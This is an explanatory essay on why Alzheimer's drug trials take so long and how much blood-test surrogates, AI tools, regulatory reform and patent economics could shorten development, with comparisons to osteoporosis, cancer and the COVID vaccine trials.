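Scans are expensive, so researchers would much rather use blood tests. The leading candidate for measurement is p-tau217, an altered form of tau whose level in the blood rises as amyloid builds up. The FDA cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The newest, from Roche, measures p-tau217 in people aged 55 and over who already have symptoms. *pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer’s* (Law, 2026) stresses that doctors should use the test as part of a wider assessment.

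*Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217 in Patients on the Continuum of Alzheimer's* evaluates the marker in 276 patients at a memory clinic. The researchers set two cutoffs and treated results between them as unclear. The other 72% of results were clear and agreed with a spinal-fluid test 95% of the time. The researchers also followed 81 patients with mild cognitive impairment for an average of 56 months. In a random pair of one patient who developed Alzheimer's and one who did not, the first would have had the higher p-tau217 about 88% of the time. The blood test can therefore predict fairly well who is likely to get worse.

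A p-tau217 blood test is useful for choosing whom to enrol in a trial. Bittner, Hibar and colleagues propose this use in *Elecsys pTau217 plasma immunoassay detection of amyloid pathology in clinical cohorts*, which found that Roche's test detected amyloid in five groups of people, with and without symptoms. Suppose a company would otherwise scan 5,000 volunteers at $5,000 each. If a blood test gave 72% of them a clear answer, the company would need only 1,400 scans and would save about $18 million. The saving may be smaller for a tau drug, because p-tau217 is only moderately accurate at showing who has tangles, according to *Plasma p-tau217 as a two-cutoff approach to improve tau-PET screening*. For either kind of drug, the blood test speeds up only recruitment.

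Judging drugs by the blood marker p-tau217 could shorten the trial itself, but the FDA has cleared p-tau217 tests only for diagnosis. The agency based its two accelerated approvals of Alzheimer's drugs on amyloid scans. Its formal biomarker qualification programme has accepted only one surrogate endpoint, for osteoporosis. A company can still ask the FDA to accept a marker for its own drug.

The tau drug diranersen shows why the FDA might hesitate to rely on a tau test. The drug reduces the amount of tau that cells make, so it could lower the test result even if nerve cells kept dying as fast as before. In its Phase 2 trial, every dose cut tau in the spinal fluid by at least half, but some doses appeared to help patients much less than others. A fall in p-tau217 might be better evidence of benefit with an amyloid antibody, which does not act on tau directly, because the fall would suggest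 that the drug had affected a later step in the disease. Researchers would still have to show, across many trials, how much benefit a given fall predicts.

### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Bone density is the only surrogate that has completed the FDA's programme, and it should have been an easy case. Doctors had measured it since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it alongside fractures, so nobody needed to collect new data. A small group of academics started the project, called SABRE, in 2013, and the FDA qualified the marker on 19 December 2025.

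The researchers spent most of the first five years getting the data. About 15 companies held it, and some files had changed owners through mergers or licensing deals, so the researchers had to trace each set and negotiate for it. They pooled 52 trials with 160,000 patients, according to UCSF, and found that a drug's effect on bone density explained more than 65% of the variation between trials in its effect on fractures. They then spent seven more years dealing with the FDA.

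The academics did this alongside their ordinary jobs, on a total budget of about $2 million, some of it from the National Dairy Council. A single Phase 3 trial with fractures as its endpoint often costs more than $500 million. Drug companies had little reason to contribute more, because any competitor can use a marker once the FDA has qualified it.

A company can now test an osteoporosis drug by measuring the change in hip bone density after 24 months, according to the FDA (2025). IFP estimates that these trials will need 500 to 1,000 patients instead of 10,000 or more, and will cost less than $100 million. They will not be much shorter, since the FDA says that fracture trials take two to five years. A company also needs to know how large a gain in density is enough. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials (2025)* estimates the smallest advantage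 over placebo that predicts fewer fractures.

Smaller trials are more likely to miss serious side effects. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its goals in a programme that enrolled more than 16,000 women, but a later analysis showed that it raised the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it. A trial of 1,000 women that used bone density as its measure of success would probably have missed the strokes. An Alzheimer's prevention pill approved on the basis of a blood test could also have a harm that its trial was too small to detect, and far more people would take it.

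IFP expects that qualifying a newly discovered marker could take several decades, because researchers must first generate the data. A project on p-tau217 that started in 2027 and took as long as SABRE would finish in 2039. The FDA can also accept markers outside its official programme. In July 2025 it let Entera Bio use bone density in its Phase 3 trial before the qualification was complete. It also accepted amyloid without any such process. Teslo thinks AI could help to find promising markers and analyse data from many trials. AI would have helped less with SABRE's main difficulties, which were scattered files, little money and slow review.

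### Mice, lab-grown tissue and virtual cells

A good simulation would save even more time than a good marker, because researchers could learn whether a drug works before giving it to anyone. Animals are the oldest substitute for patients, and how well they work depends on the disease. Rats are a good guide to osteoporosis drugs, but the mice bred for Alzheimer's research lack the tangles and widespread nerve cell death seen in patients.

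Experiments on human cells avoid the differences between species. Scientists can turn a person's skin or blood cells into stem cells, then into brain cells that carry that person's genes. They can run many experiments on these cells at once and finish them in weeks or months, though the cells are far younger than those in a patient's brain.

As most companies now use the term, a virtual cell is an AI model that learns from the results of many experiments like these and predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or genetic change that nobody has tried. Contrary Research suggests that such a model might have revealed earlier that amyloid is a symptom of Alzheimer's and not its root cause. This seems wrong, because the case for amyloid rests on inherited mutations and Down syndrome, and experiments on isolated cells could hardly have overturned that evidence. A model that steered companies away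 from amyloid would also have deprived patients of the only two drugs on sale that slow the disease. Contrary Research's modest claim that virtual cells can already be used to sort patients whose disease differs at the level of the cell is more convincing.

To test a virtual cell fairly, researchers hide some experiments from it during training and then compare its predictions with the actual results. They also check whether it beats a simple rule, such as adding up the effects of single genes. Suppose that switching off gene A lowers the amount of some protein by 20 units, and switching off gene B lowers it by 10. By this rule, switching off both should lower it by about 30. If the rule is usually close, a model can score well by adding, without having learned anything about how the genes interact. Pairs for which the true drop is 5 or 80 are therefore a better test. Alzheimer's involves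 hundreds of genes, so a model could also help most with these pairs. The test is harder still if the hidden experiments involve a type of cell that was not in the training data.

A model that passed such a test could still be poor at predicting patients' outcomes. Its prediction has to match the real cell, the cell has to match the living brain, and the change in the brain has to affect memory years later. Suppose the correlation at each of these three steps is 0.7. If each step depends only on the one before, the correlations multiply, and the model's prediction has a correlation of only 0.34 with the patient's outcome. A perfect virtual cell would raise the first correlation to 1 and the overall correlation to 0.49.

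That is a large gain in Scannell and Bosley's model, where even 0.1 matters a great deal. But a correlation of 0.49 would account for only about a quarter of the differences between drugs, so companies would still need trials to find out which ones work.

### Why better models need more trials

AI has the least data to learn from on the steps from cell to brain and from brain to memory, because that data has to come from people. Teslo describes the result as a loop. Better models need better trial data, which researchers can only get by running trials, so progress moves at the speed of the trials. Teslo proposes running many more of the small, early trials that researchers can learn from.

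AI's dependence on trials is especially strong for surrogate endpoints. In Ren and colleagues' graph of drugs' effects on amyloid and decline, each comparison between a drug and a placebo is one point, however many patients took part. Companies began testing amyloid antibodies in people in 2005, and twenty years later there were 39 points. More than half came from four antibodies that mostly had little effect on either amyloid or decline. AI can fit a better line through these points, but it cannot add one without a trial.

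AI could get more out of finished trials if researchers kept the blood samples. Researchers have measured p-tau217 in samples from the A4 prevention study, for example, and *A systematic comparison of ATN biomarkers for monitoring longitudinal cognitive changes* uses those measurements to compare how well different markers follow changes in thinking. The OpenAI Foundation hopes that AI will find combinations of blood proteins that signal disease. AI could search stored samples for combinations whose early changes predicted later decline, but many of the links it found would be false. If researchers tested 5,000 proteins that had no connection with the disease, about 250 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Researchers would have to check the best candidates in samples from other trials, and then in trials of new drugs.

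One very effective drug would do more than any of this to show which early markers matter. The approved antibodies slow decline by about a third at best, so treated and untreated patients end up fairly alike, and it is hard to tell which early changes are important. If a drug stopped decline, researchers could search its trial data for the markers that changed first in the patients who stayed well. Makers of similar drugs could then ask regulators to accept those markers as evidence. The first drug would still have to show a benefit on memory scores.

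## How much of the delay could be removed by better organisation and rules?

Finding patients takes up most of an Alzheimer's drug's time in trials. For a pill meant to act on the disease itself, the three phases take a little over nine years, of which treatment takes only about two. If recruitment took half as long and the regulatory stage took six months instead of eighteen, the time from first human dose to approval would fall from nearly eleven years to about seven.

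### Where the months go

Before a trial can recruit patients, the company writes a protocol, the plan for who may join and what doctors will measure. It also signs a contract with each clinic, gets an ethics committee's approval and, in the United States, gives the FDA 30 days to object. This start-up usually takes several months. Recruitment, treatment and follow-up come next. Researchers then clean and analyse the data, which takes a few more months, and the company applies for approval.

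Cummings and colleagues used the US trial registry to work out how long the middle steps last in the 182 Alzheimer's trials active on 1 January 2025. The table gives the average length of each of these steps, in months, for drugs meant to act on the disease.

| Type of trial | Treatment | Recruitment | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, small molecule (usually a pill) | 2 | 19 | 25 |
| Phase 2, small molecule | 10 | 25 | 40 |
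| Phase 3, small molecule | 13 | 28 | 48 |
| Phase 3, antibody or other biological drug | 35 | 40 | 78 |
| Phase 3, prevention | 49 | 50 | 97 |

"Recruitment" here is the time from the trial's start to its last main measurement, minus the length of one patient's treatment, so it includes any delay in opening clinics. The averages for the two parts do not add up exactly to the average for the whole trial. Many of the end dates are companies' forecasts.

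Only the time in the treatment column has to be long because of the disease, and its length is largely determined by how slowly and unevenly patients decline. The rest depends on people and paperwork. In a 2019 count by Cummings and colleagues, Phase 3 trials of such drugs already planned 112 weeks of treatment and 157 weeks of recruitment.

A trial can take years even if each patient is treated for less than a year. In a Phase 3 trial of sodium oligomannate, each patient took the drug or a placebo for 36 weeks, but the trial ran from March 2014 to June 2018 because it took about three and a half years to enrol 818 people (*A 36-week multicenter, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, parallel-group, phase 3 clinical trial*).

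### Why recruitment is slow

*Recruitment across two decades of NIH-funded Alzheimer's disease clinical trials* (Ritchie, Gillen and Grill, 2023) covers eleven trials that one American network of clinics began between 1999 and 2014. No trial enrolled more than one patient per clinic per month, and the median was 0.39. At the median rate, 100 clinics would need about 20 months to enrol 800 patients. Recruitment did not get faster over the period.

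Trials that overlapped recruited most slowly. The network launched a trial of huperzine A, a plant extract, while other trials were still recruiting, and it enrolled 0.18 people per clinic per month. A trial of an omega-3 supplement, which didn't compete with others in the network for patients, enrolled 0.88. It also accepted most patients and required them only to swallow a supplement. Another trial without competition required monthly infusions and enrolled 0.30, so an undemanding design seems to matter as well.

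If AI mainly supplies more drug candidates, it will help less than some people expect, because more trials will compete for the same patients. The trials active in January 2025 needed 50,109 participants and listed 4,529 clinics. If every clinic recruited at the network's median rate, filling those trials from scratch would take more than two years.

Cummings and colleagues suggest opening more clinics where more patients live. North America has about half the clinics but only about 10% of the world's people with dementia. They also suggest running more trials at each clinic, since about 80% of clinics take part in only one. That could reduce start-up work, but Ritchie and colleagues' results suggest it would slow each trial down unless the clinics also found more patients.

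### What AI has saved so far

In one year, staff checked 490 people for two trials in early Alzheimer's. Forty-five reached the consent stage and eight enrolled, according to *The current state of the screening and enrollment pipeline*. A program that read all 490 records in a minute would have saved a lot of work but found about the same eight patients. To speed up a trial, the program would have to search many more records than staff have time to read.

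There is some evidence that AI can help find patients for trials. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2025, staff at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, searched about 4,500 patients' records for people who could join a heart failure study. They enrolled 35 patients with help from a language model and 19 without it. These numbers are small, and the heart failure study did not need the amyloid scans that many Alzheimer's trials require. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health found that a similar tool, TrialGPT, cut the time clinicians spent matching patients to trials by about 40%. That would shorten a trial only if a lack of staff time was delaying it.

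For Alzheimer's itself there are mostly proposals. *Potential Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials for Alzheimer's Disease* points out that only about a third of older people without symptoms have raised amyloid, so a prevention trial has to turn most volunteers away. AI could pick out the people most likely to have raised amyloid before anyone has a scan, though blood tests can now do much of this screening.

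Companies claim they can save far more time. Formation Bio, which buys drugs and runs their trials, says it can save up to half of a trial's time by using AI for recruitment, regulatory filings and other administration. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that the company does not try to shorten the treatment period. The table shows what the claim would require in Alzheimer's. Halving a 48-month trial of a pill would leave 11 months for everything except treatment, down from 35. Halving a 78-month antibody trial would leave four months. In a prevention trial, treatment takes up half the time, so halving the trial would leave no time for recruitment.

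AI also drafts documents quickly, and if Anthropic's founders are right about Claude and trial reports, a company might save a few months per trial. Choosing better clinics might save more, because some enrol far more patients than others. In one of the trials that Ritchie and colleagues studied, the best clinic enrolled 44 patients and the worst enrolled one. But every company would want the same good clinics. Teslo expects AI to help with all these tasks only "at the margins" unless regulators change their rules.

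### What made the COVID vaccine trials fast

The COVID vaccines show how fast trials can go without much help from AI. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020 and began the large final stage on 27 July. By 14 November they had enrolled 43,548 people at 152 clinics, and on 11 December the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use.

That is about 80 people per clinic per month, roughly 200 times the median rate in the Alzheimer's trials. About 97% of those screened were able to join. The volunteers were mostly healthy adults who feared the disease and needed only two injections and some tests. A trial of a preventive Alzheimer's pill could match part of this speed, since its volunteers would also be healthy, but most would first have to qualify through a test for amyloid or tau and then stay for years.

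The companies also overlapped the phases, so the large trial could begin as soon as early results settled the dose. Alzheimer's companies could do the same to shorten gaps like the eight months between the end of lecanemab's Phase 2 trial and the start of Phase 3. But only 28% of drugs pass Phase 2, so a company that started every Phase 3 trial early would waste most of the money. During the pandemic, governments took on much of that risk. The US government paid for much of Moderna's development, and in July 2020 it agreed to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised it. Factories began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

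Regulators used rolling review, reading the data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. The practice is easy to apply to Alzheimer's drugs, and Eisai already filed its first lecanemab application in parts.

The vaccine trial was quick because infections were so common. By mid-November 2020 there had been 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, which was enough to show that the vaccine worked. Alzheimer's researchers cannot copy that speed, because they have to wait for the placebo group to decline, which happens slowly. The vaccine makers also knew which protein to target, thanks to years of work on related viruses. Copying the organisation of 2020 would therefore shorten recruitment, the gaps between phases and the review, but not the treatment period.

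### Sharing one trial among many drugs

A platform trial tests several drugs under one protocol, at the same clinics and against a shared placebo group. If each drug and each placebo group needs 100 patients, testing five drugs takes 1,000 people in separate trials and 600 in a platform trial. Most of the start-up work is also done only once. *The Alzheimer's Disease Tau Platform Clinical Trial* describes one such Phase 2 trial, which will test tau drugs alone and together with an amyloid drug.

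The US government backed this approach on a larger scale in October 2026, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, awarded up to $41 million over four years for a national platform to test ways of preventing Alzheimer's, led by Rudolph Tanzi of Mass General Brigham. According to UC San Diego, which will coordinate the clinics, the platform should test five to ten treatments, mostly combinations of existing drugs and natural products, and drop those that show too little promise. It will use the same network whose slow recruitment Ritchie and colleagues documented.

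The participants will have signs of Alzheimer's in their blood but no symptoms. Tanzi's group tested more than 4,000 approved drugs and natural products on human brain cells grown in a dish and picked out about 300. The first combination pairs ipriflavone, a soy-derived compound used for osteoporosis, with parthenolide, from the herb feverfew. *US Government Invests $41 Million in Clinical Trials to Prevent Alzheimer's Disease* (Wen, 2026) reports that ipriflavone helped immune cells in a dish swallow up to 100 times as much amyloid. Earlier this year the researchers tested the pair in 60 people over 55 with high p-tau217, hoping that p-tau217 and other blood markers would fall within six months.

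Six months is very short for a prevention trial, and it is possible because the platform measures a blood marker, p-tau217, instead of memory. Because p-tau217 is not a proven surrogate endpoint, the platform can choose candidates for larger trials but cannot prove that any of them works. The budget also suits a screening trial, at $4 million to $8 million per treatment, while a Phase 3 trial can cost hundreds of millions. Kenneth Kosik, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks the platform is well worth doing because it is fairly cheap and tests many treatments at once. If it found a promising treatment in late 2030 and that treatment went into a Phase 3 prevention trial of average length, the trial would finish around the end of 2038.

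### Australia's early trials

In Australia a company can start most early trials once a research ethics committee has approved them. The company notifies the national regulator but does not need its permission. The committee's own doctors and toxicologists check the science, and the regulator can inspect the trial or stop it. In the United States both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan. Teslo says Australian clinics can start giving patients the drug about twice as fast, a figure that comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

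She proposes that the United States copy the system for most first trials of small molecules. Ethics boards would need more expertise. The FDA could still stop a trial and would still step in for risky treatments such as new gene therapies.

For any one Alzheimer's drug the gain would be small, perhaps a few months out of eleven years, and companies can already run their first trials in Australia. Teslo argues more convincingly that the savings would add up when early trials lead to improved drugs that need early trials of their own, since each round would be a few months shorter. This would matter most for targets researchers still know little about.

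### What the FDA has changed

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI in drug applications. Under the draft, a company must state exactly what question its model answers, how much the decision depends on the model and what would happen if the model were wrong, and then provide evidence to match. The guidance does not cover AI used only to find drugs or speed up office work. In December 2025 the agency accepted its first AI tool for general use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies.

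The FDA has also tried to speed up its own work. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace many animal tests with computer models and human cells, starting with tests of antibody drugs. In June it gave its reviewers an AI assistant called Elsa and created vouchers for drugs of national priority, which promise a decision within one or two months of a complete application. A voucher could cut about a year from the 18 months usually allowed for an Alzheimer's drug.

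The largest change is in how much evidence the FDA expects. It has traditionally wanted two convincing trials, though it could accept one with supporting evidence. In February 2026 two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus supporting evidence would now be the default. This is a smaller change for Alzheimer's drugs, because lecanemab had already won full approval on a single Phase 3 trial. It would also save more money than time, because companies usually run their two Phase 3 trials at the same time. Dropping one saves time only because the other no longer competes with it for patients.

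### The risk of approving drugs that do not work

A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to help in both of two trials. How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs companies test are useless. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter Phase 3, that only 50 of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 45 working drugs and about 24 useless ones would pass, so about a third of the successes would be false. With two trials each, about 40 working drugs would pass, and most likely no useless ones. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones would pass a single trial, so fewer than 3% of the successes would be false.

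The supporting evidence the FDA asks for should lower these error rates. But Alzheimer's drugs have so far been much closer to the first case than the second. Better candidates would make looser rules safer, so the optimists' case for reform gets stronger if AI first shows it can pick drugs that work.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that the FDA state what uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, and accept a cheaper method wherever it resolves the same uncertainty. For a near-copy of an existing antibody, laboratory comparisons can often replace a trial of benefit. For a drug aimed at an Alzheimer's target that nobody has tested in people, they would require a clinical trial even if a model predicted success with high confidence. They would also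 have companies check their models against patient outcomes rather than other models.

A bad approval can also delay the drugs that come after it. *The current state of the screening and enrollment pipeline* raises the possibility that the new amyloid antibodies are already making trial recruitment harder. Patients who can get an approved drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo, even if that drug doesn't work.

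## Who pays for long trials and for the treatment afterwards?

Drug companies pay for most large trials of new drugs. Before starting one, a company compares the trial's cost with what the drug could earn before competitors can copy it. A slow trial costs more and leaves the company less time to earn the money back. Using AI to discover drugs more cheaply does little to solve either problem, because by then the company has already found its drug. AI would help much more by finding drugs that are more likely to work.

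### How a slow trial uses up a patent

A US patent usually lasts 20 years from the date of application. Companies nearly always apply before the first human trial, since a competitor might otherwise patent the molecule. The time from the start of trials to the first sale, called the commercialisation lag, therefore uses up part of the 20 years.

Two American rules reduce the loss of patent time. A company can get back half a year of patent for each year its drug spent in trials, up to five years, as long as the patent then lasts no more than 14 years after approval. The FDA also keeps copies of a new pill off the market for about five years after approval, and copies of a new antibody for 12, even if the patent has run out.

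The table applies these rules to a pill whose maker applied for the patent two years before the first trial. The two Alzheimer's timelines combine average trial lengths with an 18-month review. The last column shows what $1 billion a year in profit during the protected years would be worth when trials begin, if the company discounts future profit by 10% a year.

| Pill | Years from first trial to approval | Patent years left at approval | Protected years after both rules | Value when trials begin |
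|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a fast-moving disease | 5 | 13 | 14 | $4.6 billion |
| To treat Alzheimer's | 11 | 7 | 12 | $2.4 billion |
| To prevent Alzheimer's | 15 | 3 | 8 | $1.3 billion |
| To prevent a disease even slower to test | 18 | 0 | 5 | $0.7 billion |

If both earned the same yearly profit, the Alzheimer's prevention pill would be worth barely a quarter as much as the pill for a fast-moving disease. An antibody that took 15 years would have 12 protected years, compared with eight for a pill, so American rules favour antibodies for prevention, even though pills are far cheaper to make and give to people.

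Work on a drug can end because its patent will soon expire. Marcus repeats Emilia Javorsky's example of the cancer drug tanespimycin, which was difficult to make and had so little patent life left that more spending on it was hard to justify.

In a simple model of the decision, a company pays for trials if

p × N × π ≥ c

where p is the chance that the drug reaches the market, N is the number of protected years after discounting, π is the yearly profit and c is the cost of the trials. The cost of discovery does not appear, because the company has already spent that money. Finding the molecule faster doesn't increase N either, since the patent clock starts only once there is a molecule to patent. Faster animal testing after that date does help a little. If it saved one year, the Alzheimer's prevention pill would have nine protected years, and its value would rise by about 8%. Cutting three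 years from the trials would raise it by about 60%, and doubling p would raise it by 100%.

### The missing cancer trials

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) introduces the model and tests it on cancer. Researchers usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longest in the cancers that kill most slowly. A company paid for one trial in prostate cancer that had spread, which followed patients for a median of about 13 months and took three years in total. The US government paid for a trial in prostate cancer that had not spread, which followed patients for nine years and took 18 years in total.

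The economists divided cancer patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. For each group, they counted the trials registered between 1973 and 2011 that its patients could join, and used the five-year survival rate as a proxy for the commercialisation lag. Each 10-percentage-point increase in survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, while more than 17,000 enrolled people whose cancer had come back.

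That pattern alone doesn't show that long trials deter companies. Early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or patients might want drugs for the deadliest cancers most. To test whether trial length mattered, the economists looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted blood counts and similar measures as surrogate endpoints. Companies used surrogates in 92% of approvals for these blood cancers and 53% of approvals for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival, and they showed no link between longer survival and fewer trials.

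Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers. This is the study's most persuasive result, because if blood cancers were simply easier to treat, they should have had more trials in this group too.

Governments also ran fewer trials where patients survived longer, but the drop was steeper for companies. Among trials with a known sponsor, essentially all that ran for more than 20 years had public funding. All six drugs or vaccines that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied on a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

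The economists estimated from the comparison with blood cancers that shortening the lag by one year increases research investment by 7 to 23%. If that holds for Alzheimer's and the effect compounds each year, cutting four years from development through faster recruitment and review would increase investment by about 30 to 130%. AI might account for some of the time saved.

Teslo describes the study's 112% gap as extra private investment, but it measures the difference in the number of trials, whoever paid for them. About half the trials had no recorded sponsor, which weakens the comparison between companies and governments. The economists also could not tell how much of the effect came from patents and how much from managers who want quick returns. They valued the life lost among Americans diagnosed in 2003 at $89 billion, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from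 $7 billion to $172 billion.

If patents are the main reason companies underinvest in long trials, starting the patent term at approval would help. However, the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) notes a worry that stronger patents can hold back later research. Good surrogate endpoints would help whether or not patents are the main reason, because they would shorten the trials.

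### Osteoporosis had good drugs and lost its investors

Osteoporosis shows what can happen when candidate drugs are good but trials stay expensive. Tests in rats reliably predict which drugs will work, and 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed. More than 10 million Americans have the disease, and about a quarter of those who break a hip die within a year. Yet Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development.

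Osteoporosis trials that count fractures need 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Merck spent 12 years and the equivalent of about $1.6 billion on odanacatib, then abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke. *Proxy Praxis*, the Institute for Progress series on surrogate endpoints, quotes Miranda Toledano, whose small company is developing one of the few new drug candidates. She says the company could not have afforded a Phase 3 trial that counted fractures. Alan Ezekowitz, who advises a venture capital firm, says investors avoid promising new targets, some with genetic evidence behind them, because the trials cost too much.

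Companies spend about $900 million for each success, because a trial costs $750 million and 83.7% succeed. If AI made every drug succeed, that would fall only to $750 million. A trial that measures bone density instead, which the FDA has accepted since December 2025, might cost less than $100 million.

Weak demand may also be part of the explanation. Older osteoporosis drugs are cheap, yet fewer than 15% of people who have broken a bone because of the disease receive any drug for it. Since 2019, few people have taken the newest drug, romosozumab, because of its price, its injections and a warning about heart risks. If cheap trials don't bring companies back to osteoporosis in the next few years, the cost of proving benefit was probably not the main obstacle.

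Unlike osteoporosis, Alzheimer's has no cheap drug that slows the disease, so a good drug would face less competition. Alzheimer's drug candidates also fail far more often, so better prediction could save much more money.

### What an Alzheimer's drug costs and could earn

*The costs of developing treatments for Alzheimer's disease* (Cummings, Goldman and colleagues, 2021) estimates that private companies spent $42.5 billion on Alzheimer's trials between 1995 and June 2021. NeurologyLive reports that more than $24.1 billion of this went to Phase 3 trials. Of 235 drugs, 117 had failed, 112 were still in development and six had reached the market. Five of the six treat only symptoms, and the sixth was aducanumab.

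That comes to about $7 billion per approved drug, but the figure is too high as a guide to future costs. The total includes money spent on drugs still in trials at the time, including lecanemab and donanemab, but it is divided among only the six approved drugs. Two of the four researchers worked for Biogen, which benefits if people think Alzheimer's drugs are very expensive to develop.

In a 2023 review quoted by Healthcare Economist, the economists Chandra, Coile and Mommaerts put the cost of developing an Alzheimer's drug at $5.6 billion, compared with about $2.5 billion for drugs in general. They write that the Alzheimer's figure rests on "a host of assumptions" and attribute it largely to preclinical work and Phase 3. AI could make some of the preclinical work cheaper. But if most of the $5.6 billion is the cost of failures, doubling the success rate would save far more, perhaps nearly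 half.

Better organisation might save just as much. RTI International's *Better infrastructure for Alzheimer's drug research could cut costs by 65%* estimated that a set of reforms, including shared public and private investment, would save nearly $4 billion per successful drug. This is an older forecast, and nobody has tried the full set of reforms.

Companies keep trying because the market could be enormous. If a million people took a drug at $20,000 a year, it would bring in $20 billion a year, and two years of sales would almost equal everything companies spent on Alzheimer's trials in those 26 years. Suppose half the revenue were profit. On the 11-year timeline, a drug certain to succeed would be worth about $24 billion at the start of trials. At the 5.3% success rate for neurology drugs, it would be worth about $1.3 billion, enough to pay for a full set of trials, but at the old Alzheimer's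 rate of 1 in 230, it would be worth about $100 million, less than many Phase 3 trials cost.

A large market can make up for long trials, but only if a drug has a reasonable chance of success. AI could change the economics most by improving that chance, provided investors believe its predictions. So far, AI-designed drugs have not done clearly better than others in Phase 2, so investors have little reason to raise their estimates for Alzheimer's drugs.

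In the cancer data, a group with twice as many patients had only about 18% more trials when survival was held constant. These estimates suggest that shortening the commercialisation lag by a year increases investment about as much as doubling the number of patients.

### Treatments that nobody can profit from testing

For treatments that anyone can copy, such as lithium orotate or the off-patent shingles vaccine, π is close to zero. The model predicts that no company will pay for the trial, however large the benefit to patients.

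The evidence for lithium comes mostly from the laboratory. Bruce Yankner's group at Harvard measured metals in people's brains after death and found that only lithium was clearly scarcer in those with mild cognitive impairment. Amyloid plaques seem to trap it. Mice on a low-lithium diet developed more plaques and more altered tau. Lithium orotate, which plaques trap less easily, reversed the damage and restored their memory. But many treatments have cured Alzheimer's in mice and failed in people, and low lithium in patients could be a result of the disease rather than its cause.

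The shingles vaccine has much better evidence in people because of how Wales introduced it in 2013. People born on or after 2 September 1933 could have it, while anyone born earlier never qualified. People born a week either side of that date should otherwise be alike, so comparing them is almost like a randomised trial. A Stanford-led team did this with more than 280,000 health records. Over seven years, getting the vaccine reduced the chance of a dementia diagnosis by about 3.5 percentage points, a relative reduction of about a fifth.

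That result is hard to explain away, but the benefit appeared mainly in women, and the records cover dementia of all kinds. A trial could settle the matter. If 17.5% of unvaccinated people and 14% of vaccinated people developed dementia, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for deaths and dropouts. Applied Clinical Trials' *Osteoporosis Clinical Trials, Not for the Faint-Hearted* gives an average Phase 3 cost of $26,000 per patient, which would bring the total to about $120 million. The trial would take seven years, plus time for recruitment.

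Governments have a reason to pay that companies lack, because they cover much of the cost of dementia care. RTI International estimated that faster Alzheimer's drug development could avoid $100 billion in care costs. If a shingles trial had even a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a tenth of those savings, the expected saving would be $1 billion, about eight times the cost of the trial. Governments still pay for few such trials, and philanthropic grants cover only some of the gap.

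AI could widen the funding gap, because each new use it suggests for a cheap drug would need a trial that no company would sponsor. AI could also look for more natural experiments like the Welsh birthday rule. These could be very valuable, because they cost little and would show which treatments most deserve funding.

### After approval

A company recovers what it spent only if patients take the drug, and the first two Alzheimer's drugs that slow the disease have sold slowly. Eisai launched lecanemab in the United States at a list price of $26,500 a year, and Lilly charged about $32,000 for the first year of donanemab. Eighteen months of lecanemab costs about $40,000 at list price and delays decline by about five months, so each month of delay costs about $8,000. That figure would fall if the delay kept growing with longer treatment.

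The drug is only part of the cost of treatment. Patients need a scan or another test to confirm that they have amyloid, then several MRI scans in the first months to check for brain swelling and bleeding. A million lecanemab patients, each getting an infusion every two weeks, would need 26 million clinic visits a year. Donanemab requires one infusion a month, and doctors can stop it once a scan shows that the plaques have gone.

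Regulators in all three of lecanemab's major markets have now approved a version that patients inject under the skin, according to the *Interim Report for the period July–September 2026* from BioArctic, the Swedish company that developed the drug with Eisai. Home injections save clinic visits, but patients still need the tests and MRI scans.

BioArctic's *Sales of Leqembi® totaled 32.2 billion yen in the third quarter 2026* (2026) gives lecanemab's worldwide revenue for July to September, about $215 million at 150 yen to the dollar. That would cover about 32,000 people at the American list price. Prices are lower in some countries, so the true number is probably higher, but even 100,000 patients would be fewer than 1 in 500 of the people living with dementia. Many of the others are too ill for the drug or have a different disease.

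Eli Lilly's results suggest that price alone does not keep patients away. *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) reports revenue of $24.4 billion, up 39% from a year earlier, and attributes this mainly to Mounjaro and Zepbound, its drugs for diabetes and obesity. Zepbound's US list price at launch was more than $12,000 a year, but patients inject it at home and can see on the scales that it works. People taking lecanemab still get worse, only more slowly, and cannot tell how they would have fared without it.

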